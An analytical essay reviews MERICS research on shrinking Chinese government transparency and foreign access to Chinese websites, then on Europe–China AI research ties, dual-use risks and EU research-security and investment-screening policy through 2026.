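Vincent Brussee and von Carnap examine whether the Chinese government publishes less than it used to, and whether foreigners can open what it does publish, in *The Increasing Challenge of Obtaining Information from Xi's China* (February 2024). MERICS's publication list names only von Carnap, but the report's cover names both, as does the page for a related MERICS podcast, *The challenge of obtaining information from China, with Vincent Brussee*.

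To answer the first question, they used the serial numbers that Chinese authorities give to policy documents. If documents 5 and 7 are online but 6 is not, the government has probably withheld 6. By this measure, the State Council published 88 percent of its documents in 2015 and 68 percent in 2022. The share also fell in four of the six provinces they checked. They then collected the titles of unpublished documents cited in published ones and used them to compare openness by subject. The government was more open about health, employment and prices than about technology and finance. The science ministry never released its five-year plan for science and innovation, which was due in 2022.

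Chinese courts published 63 percent fewer judgments in 2022 than in 2020. Several important databases, including CNKI, Wind (financial data), and Qichacha and Tianyancha (company data), restricted access for foreigners. Laws and regulations generally stayed public because people and businesses have to follow them.

Many links to official documents broke for ordinary reasons. Of 3,863 links to documents from 2021 tested in July 2023, 22 percent no longer worked, mostly because a website had changed or was unreachable. Only 2 percent of all the links failed because someone had removed the document from a site that still worked.

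For the second question, they tried to open 1,000 popular commercial websites and 517 government sites from abroad, and checked that the sites worked inside China. About 91 percent of the commercial sites and 74 percent of the government sites loaded. Only 3 percent of the government sites explicitly refused foreign visitors, and half of those were in Anhui province. They also looked for China's 58 largest apps in German app stores, and found 30 in Apple's and 24 in Google's. The Google figure is less informative because China bans Google, so many developers never make a version for Google's store.

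Brussee and von Carnap conclude that information from China will become more "curated" but will not vanish, because the government needs openness to fight corruption and keep the economy running. They expect foreign debate to rely on fewer sources and to drift toward extremes, such as the belief that China is about to collapse or to take over the world. They doubt that Europeans can do much to change Chinese policy, and advise companies and governments to find out which Chinese sources they depend on.

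The size of the decline depends on the starting year. The State Council's publication rate peaked in 2015, after Xi had made transparency part of his campaign against corruption, and the 2022 rate was the lowest only since 2013. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024), an article on the problems the decline causes for analysts, also finds signs of a lasting trend but notes that the comparison is with an unusually open period.

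### A larger test in 2025

In November 2025, Brussee returned to the question with a much larger test, trying to load all 13,508 official government websites from 14 places (Brussee 2026, *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*). Of these sites, 91 percent loaded from Shanghai, about two-thirds from Hong Kong and Taiwan, and less than half from everywhere else.

The share of sites that loaded was much lower than the 74 percent in the earlier test, but the two samples differ. The earlier one covered the most visited government sites, while the new one includes thousands of small local offices with poor connections. Brussee found clear blocking of foreigners on roughly 10 percent of sites. Most of the other failures were requests that timed out, which he attributes mainly to bottlenecks in China's network. The new test also detected sites whose addresses cannot be looked up from abroad,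 a method the 2024 report had not counted as blocking.

These results support the earlier finding that access is poor, but weaken the claim that Beijing has ordered a general shutdown. Brussee attributes the blocking to how officials are assessed. A leak or an online scandal can make a government website automatically fail its inspection, but inspectors do not test whether the site loads abroad, so local officials have more reason to block foreign users than to let them in. He calls this evidence circumstantial because the authorities rarely explain such decisions.

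The government says its concern is that documents which are harmless on their own can reveal secrets when combined. In a 2022 document, the State Council told officials to guard against this, and regulations followed in 2024. Blocking foreign traffic can also protect websites from attacks that flood them with requests. Slightly under half of these attacks came from abroad in 2019.

These are real risks, but Chinese officials define cybersecurity broadly enough to include political embarrassment. In 2022 the UN human rights office used material from Chinese government websites in its report on possible crimes against humanity in Xinjiang. The authorities then took several of those sources offline and later put them back without the sensitive parts.

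## How closely are Europe and China tied together in AI?

In *AI Entanglements*, Arcesati, Chang and colleagues (2023) counted 36,951 AI papers written jointly by European and Chinese scientists from 2017 to 2022, with more than twice as many in 2021 as in 2017. Von Carnap and three colleagues wrote the report with support from the German Foreign Office. Unlike *Fragmenting Cyberspace*, it has no separate bylines for its chapters, so its findings are credited to all four authors.

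Europe's AI ties with China are close in research, especially for the United Kingdom, but limited in investment. The authors worry most that some joint research could help the Chinese military or police. They oppose a general cutoff and argue that Europe should stop only the most dangerous projects.

### Counting papers and deals

The team took its papers from OpenAlex, an open database of academic publications. It counted a paper as joint if at least one author was at an institution in China, including Hong Kong, and at least one was at an institution in the EU, the UK, Norway or Switzerland. To find papers about AI, the team searched full texts for a long list of keywords, such as "reinforcement learning", and kept the matching papers that OpenAlex had also labeled as AI. It assigned companies to the country of their headquarters, so Siemens researchers in China count as German and Huawei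 researchers in Germany count as Chinese.

To study investment, the team searched Crunchbase, a commercial database of company funding, for deals in AI companies over the same six years. They also profiled research labs and contacted about 40 practitioners and experts, eight of whom gave anonymous interviews.

| What the team counted | Number | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint papers with a UK partner | 17,266 | 36,951 joint papers | 47% |
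| Joint papers with Chinese military or military-linked institutions | 16,386 | 36,951 joint papers | 44% |
| Mentions of a funder that named a Chinese one | 37,877 | 47,745 mentions | 79% |
| Deals in European AI companies with a Chinese investor | 98 | 8,037 deals | 1.2% |
| Deals in Chinese AI companies with a European investor | 81 | 2,165 deals | 3.7% |

The authors describe the 16,386 papers as "roughly half" of the total, but the share is 44 percent. The true share may be lower, because the paper counts in their list of the institutions involved add up to only 13,974, or 38 percent, even though a paper with two such partners would be counted twice. The 16,386 may cover more institutions than the list does, but the authors do not explain the gap.

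British universities depend on these ties more than Chinese ones do. In 2021, 21 percent of the UK's AI papers had a Chinese co-author, up from 11 percent in 2017. Papers with British partners averaged only 3 percent of China's English-language output. The authors think many of the "European" co-authors are Chinese students and young researchers working in Europe, so the UK could lose people as well as papers if it restricted collaboration.

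Germany comes second, with 12 percent of the joint papers. The Technical University of Munich has 1,348, more than twice as many as any other German institution. Of the 527 German institutions involved, 370 have fewer than ten. A separate count in ReConnect China's *Current patterns, drivers, barriers, challenges and future cooperation options* also puts Munich near the top in the EU, behind Delft. Most joint papers come from personal contacts between researchers, without a formal partnership between their institutions, which makes them hard to regulate.

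The funding totals make the ties look closer than the number of deals does. Chinese AI companies raised about 11.2 billion euros in funding rounds that European investors joined, and European companies raised about 1.4 billion in rounds with Chinese investors. But both totals include money from all the other investors in those rounds. A single loan to the ride-hailing company Didi, from lenders including HSBC and Barclays, makes up about an eighth of the larger total. Europe's role is small compared with that of American investors, who joined 17 percent of Chinese AI deals between 2015 and 2021, according to a study cited in the paper.

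### What the counts miss

The team searched only for papers in English, although about 80 percent of China's AI papers in 2020 appeared only in Chinese-language journals. Arcesati and colleagues checked CNKI, the Chinese paper database, and found that very few of its AI papers had European or American co-authors. The number of joint papers is therefore probably about right, but the data greatly overstate their importance to Chinese research. Joint papers made up 8 percent of China's English-language AI papers in 2021, but less than 2 percent of all its AI papers if the 80 percent figure also held that year.

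The funding figure is weaker because only about half of the papers disclosed a source, and the team counted mentions of funders without knowing how much each gave. A paper that lists four small Chinese funds and one large European one would count as 80 percent Chinese, so the figure does not show that China pays for four-fifths of the research.

Arcesati was more cautious in Science|Business' *Europe still working with China on military and surveillance uses* (2023), saying that the research seemed to be driven more by Chinese initiative, which might influence its priorities. A European university manager told the team that the Chinese side typically wanted knowledge, while the European side was more interested in the money.

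Crunchbase lists an investor's headquarters, which may not be where the money comes from, so a Chinese-controlled fund based in a third country does not count as Chinese. The authors cite a study in which this method undercounted Chinese investment in American companies by 25 percent. An error of the same size in Europe would raise the Chinese share of deals from 1.2 to about 1.6 percent, which is still small, but the method could miss individual deals that matter for security.

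The team also left out patents, so it probably missed some of the work companies do together. ReConnect China counted both patents and papers.

The data on subjects are the least reliable. OpenAlex assigns subject labels automatically, and its most common label for these AI papers is "quantum mechanics", which it gives to 10,329 of them, more than a quarter. It is very unlikely that so many are really about quantum physics. "Biology" also ranks above "computer vision". The ranking is therefore a rough guide at best to what the two sides study together.

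### Which papers are dangerous?

Much AI research is dual-use, meaning its results can serve both civilian and military or surveillance purposes. The same image-recognition technique can help a doctor find cancer cells or help the police pick out the faces of an ethnic minority.

Up to 10,051 of the joint papers involve the "Seven Sons of National Defense", nominally civilian universities that supply research and staff to China's military and arms industry. European scientists have also worked with such universities on medicine and the environment, so a partner's military link is not enough to make a paper risky. Institutions under direct military control account for at most about 1,800, or 5 percent, of all joint papers.

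The choice of institutions is open to dispute. The team left Tsinghua University out of its risk assessment, although Tsinghua does important military AI research and trains military students. But the annex lists Peking University as a military risk because a state agency for the defense industry supervises it.

The authors therefore looked at the partner and the application together. They grouped the risky institutions by their ties, for example to the military or the police, and searched their joint papers for words that suggest a matching use. For police partners these included "emotion recognition", and for military ones "target tracking". The annex gives 34 examples of what they found, including these:

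- In 2017, a researcher at Cranfield University in Britain published work on missile guidance with the Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons.
- In 2021, a researcher at the University of Huddersfield, also in Britain, helped develop a way to detect "abnormal" group behavior in video. The Chinese partner, the Xi'an University of Posts and Telecommunications, runs joint labs with the police ministry, the MPS.
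- In 2022, a researcher at the German military's university in Munich and colleagues at a Chinese military university published a method for identifying buildings in aerial or satellite images. Automated targeting systems need this kind of ability.

These cases are hard to defend, but others on the list are less clear. The list includes, among papers that could help Chinese information operations, one by researchers at Leiden University and China's National University of Defense Technology on transferring fashion styles from one person to another. The technique might help someone fake a picture, but so might much ordinary research on image generation.

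The authors do not say how many of the 16,386 papers combine a risky partner with a risky use. Governments would need that number to judge the size of the problem. It would be hard to produce, because the team usually could not tell which department a Chinese co-author worked in. Shenzhen University, for example, has 581 papers in the data and hosts a defense lab for automatic target recognition, but the team does not know whether any of the university's co-authors work in that lab.

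### Siemens in Beijing, Huawei in Europe

Companies move knowledge in both directions. In 2019, Siemens chose Beijing for its first AI lab outside Germany. It wanted Chinese engineers, customers who already understood AI, and a place to experiment quickly. The lab works mainly on industrial AI, automation and machine perception. American export controls have made it harder for Siemens to buy powerful chips, and it now has to check its research partners more carefully.

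Siemens also studies safe and responsible AI with Chinese partners, and the authors argue that closing the lab would waste this chance to influence Chinese practice. Their evidence is an interview with a company representative, who had an obvious interest in defending the lab.

Huawei came to Europe for similar reasons. In 2019 it promised to spend 100 million euros over five years on an AI program there, and it has recruited prominent European scientists. Its labs in Zurich, Paris and London do mostly basic research, but the one in Dublin works on biometric surveillance. Huawei researchers wrote 534 papers with European partners between 2017 and 2022. Some had co-authors at Chinese defense universities, and some dealt with facial recognition.

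The authors describe Siemens as benefiting from Chinese talent, but their heading on Huawei accuses it of "poaching" Europe's. That is a double standard, since both companies went abroad to hire skilled people. The better reason for treating Huawei differently is its documented involvement in Chinese surveillance projects. The authors ask for transparency about Huawei's labs so that Europeans can debate which ones they want, and say that joint work aimed at surveillance or defense is not in Europe's interest. Dutch lawmakers and universities had already held such a debate after Huawei gave 3.5 million euros to an Amsterdam university lab for research on search engines.

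### The argument for selective limits

The authors argue against a general cutoff, partly because governments can't stop ideas at the border as they can chips. Even if Europe ended all collaboration, Chinese researchers could still read most of its scientists' results in published papers. Europe would also lose access to a country that leads in fields such as computer vision, and to joint work on drug discovery, early cancer detection and energy use in 5G networks. The authors also fear that isolation would make Chinese AI research more secretive.

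They add that papers with Chinese co-authors receive more citations than other European papers. This is weak support, because papers by international teams tend to get more citations anyway, perhaps only because they reach a larger audience.

The four authors also see AI safety as a reason not to cut China off. They report concerns that increasingly capable systems "could pose serious social and even existential risks" without a similar effort on safety and alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. "This requires different countries to work together," they write, calling China's participation in the British AI safety summit of November 2023 an encouraging sign. In their conclusion, they warn that cutting China off would sacrifice opportunities "to ensure the safe development and deployment of AI".

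This text was co-written, so it would be wrong to quote it as von Carnap's own position. The study's data also provide little support for that position. The team searched for terms including "AI alignment" and "control problem" but did not report how many joint papers dealt with safety. Their one concrete example is the research at Siemens.

They offer EU member states six options:

1. Map European and Chinese strengths and weaknesses in AI, and use the results to decide where to cooperate.
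2. Invest in European labs and startups, and train and keep more AI specialists, including Chinese ones.
3. Set up a body that helps researchers check Chinese partners.
4. Consider screening staff in sensitive fields, without discriminating by nationality.
5. Consider export controls on more items, such as some specialized AI software and trained models.
6. Study whether to screen European investment in sensitive Chinese sectors.

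Some evidence supports the third option. In one case, the speech-technology company iFlytek, which has built monitoring tools for the Chinese police, approached a European researcher. In another, a European mathematician who worked on target recognition was about to invite a Chinese scientist who worked on killer drones. Both Europeans listened to security advice, and neither collaboration went ahead.

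### Too lenient or too strict?

Someone who wants tighter limits could reply that researchers cannot do the checks this approach requires. Four specialists with a large dataset often could not identify a co-author's department, and a busy professor is unlikely to do better. An export-control officer at a European university told the team that scientists there routinely did "clearly dual-use" AI research with military- and security-linked Chinese partners, and that most of it was not basic research, which EU controls exempt. A blacklist of institutions would be easier to enforce. One European company interviewed already refuses to work with Chinese universities that are on the US government's trade blacklist.

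This objection is convincing for institutions under direct military control, where a ban would affect at most 5 percent of the joint papers, but less so for the Seven Sons, where a ban would also stop medical and environmental research. The authors partly accept it. They say a government-imposed cutoff seems necessary where the risks are prohibitive, and that governments should consider barring students of universities with military or security links from studying some AI subjects.

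The opposite objection is that limits achieve little. If a Chinese military engineer can read a published paper, Europe gains almost nothing by refusing to write papers with that engineer's colleagues, and it loses skilled partners. The authors answer that people also pass on knowledge while they work together. That is plausible, since a paper rarely includes everything its authors learned, but the study does not measure how much knowledge moves this way. Arcesati acknowledged to Science|Business that screening might lead to discrimination by nationality or ethnicity, but thought Europe needed some new protection.

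Scientists in Germany still stress the "risks of not engaging" while security circles call for more caution, according to *Fragmented Europe* (2026), a report by ETNC, a network of European think tanks.

### European policy since 2023

The data soon reappeared in *China's AI Development Model in an Era of Technological Deglobalization* (Arcesati, 2024), a policy brief about how China was adapting to American technology restrictions. Arcesati cites the 3.7 percent figure for European investment and the finding that the Chinese government provided 60 percent of disclosed funding. She is the brief's only named author, so it is not von Carnap's work. Arcesati also writes that Chinese co-authors are more likely to start collaborations. In November 2023 she had said only that the large number of Chinese authors on each paper could point to this.

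The brief, also published on the MERICS website, concluded that Europe had "limited appetite for radical restrictions" on research with China. That was a fair description in 2024, but EU policy has since become stricter. In December 2025, the European Commission adopted new rules for Horizon Europe, the EU's main research program, for 2026 and 2027. Organizations established in China can no longer join any of its "innovation actions" and can join its other research projects only where the rules make an exception, according to AcademicJobs' *What the Horizon Europe Policy Shift Means for EU-China Research Ties*. The restrictions cover the part of the program that includes AI, chips and quantum computing. Exceptions remain in areas such as food and agriculture.

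This is closer to a blanket ban than to the selective approach in *AI Entanglements*, since it applies to cancer labs as well as missile institutes. It may also have little effect on the ties that Arcesati and colleagues measured. They found only 49 EU-funded AI-related projects with Chinese partners, and the Chinese government had funded those partners since 2015. Most joint papers come from informal contacts, which the new rules don't cover. British universities, which account for almost half of the papers, follow their own government's rules, though ETNC expects tighter limits there too.

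Some of the other changes resemble the team's proposals. The Chinese business site Huxiu reports in *81%在欧中企感到不安* (2026) that the EU plans a center of expertise on research security to help universities check foreign partners. In November 2026 the EU announced plans for a fund, starting at 50 billion euros, to invest in AI, quantum computing and other critical technologies, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Plans 50-bn-euro Fund for AI, Quantum* (2026).

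Progress on outbound investment has been slower. In January 2025 the Commission asked member states to review their companies' investments abroad in chips, AI and quantum technology, going back to 2021. Reuters reported that the request was not binding. It also did not single out any country, whereas the American rules target certain Chinese companies, according to the law firm Sidley's *EU Addresses Technology Leakage Through Outbound Investment Monitoring* (2025). The review is close to the study that the team had proposed. Final reports were due by June 30, 2026. Before that deadline, *2026 FDI and National Security Review*, a guide by the law firm Dechert, called progress toward an EU screening system "gradual", because investment policy is mainly up to member states.

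The EU has moved faster on inbound investment. Anadolu Ajansı's *AB, stratejik sektörlerdeki yabancı yatırımları sıkı denetimden* reports that member states approved rules in June 2026 requiring every EU country to screen foreign investment in sensitive areas, including AI. The rules also cover foreign investors who buy through a subsidiary in the EU, which closes off one way Chinese ownership could escape notice, but governments still make the final decision on each deal.

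China has become stronger as both a partner and a rival. ETNC cites an Australian think tank's tracker that puts China ahead in research on 66 of 74 technologies. In a MERICS survey of 766 China experts and observers in Europe, nearly 80 percent expected China to make major or very major progress in AI in 2026. As China's lead grows, European scientists lose more by not collaborating with it. Europe is also less likely to slow the Chinese military by withholding its own research, so the case for limiting collaboration now depends more on keeping European scientists out of weapons and surveillance projects.
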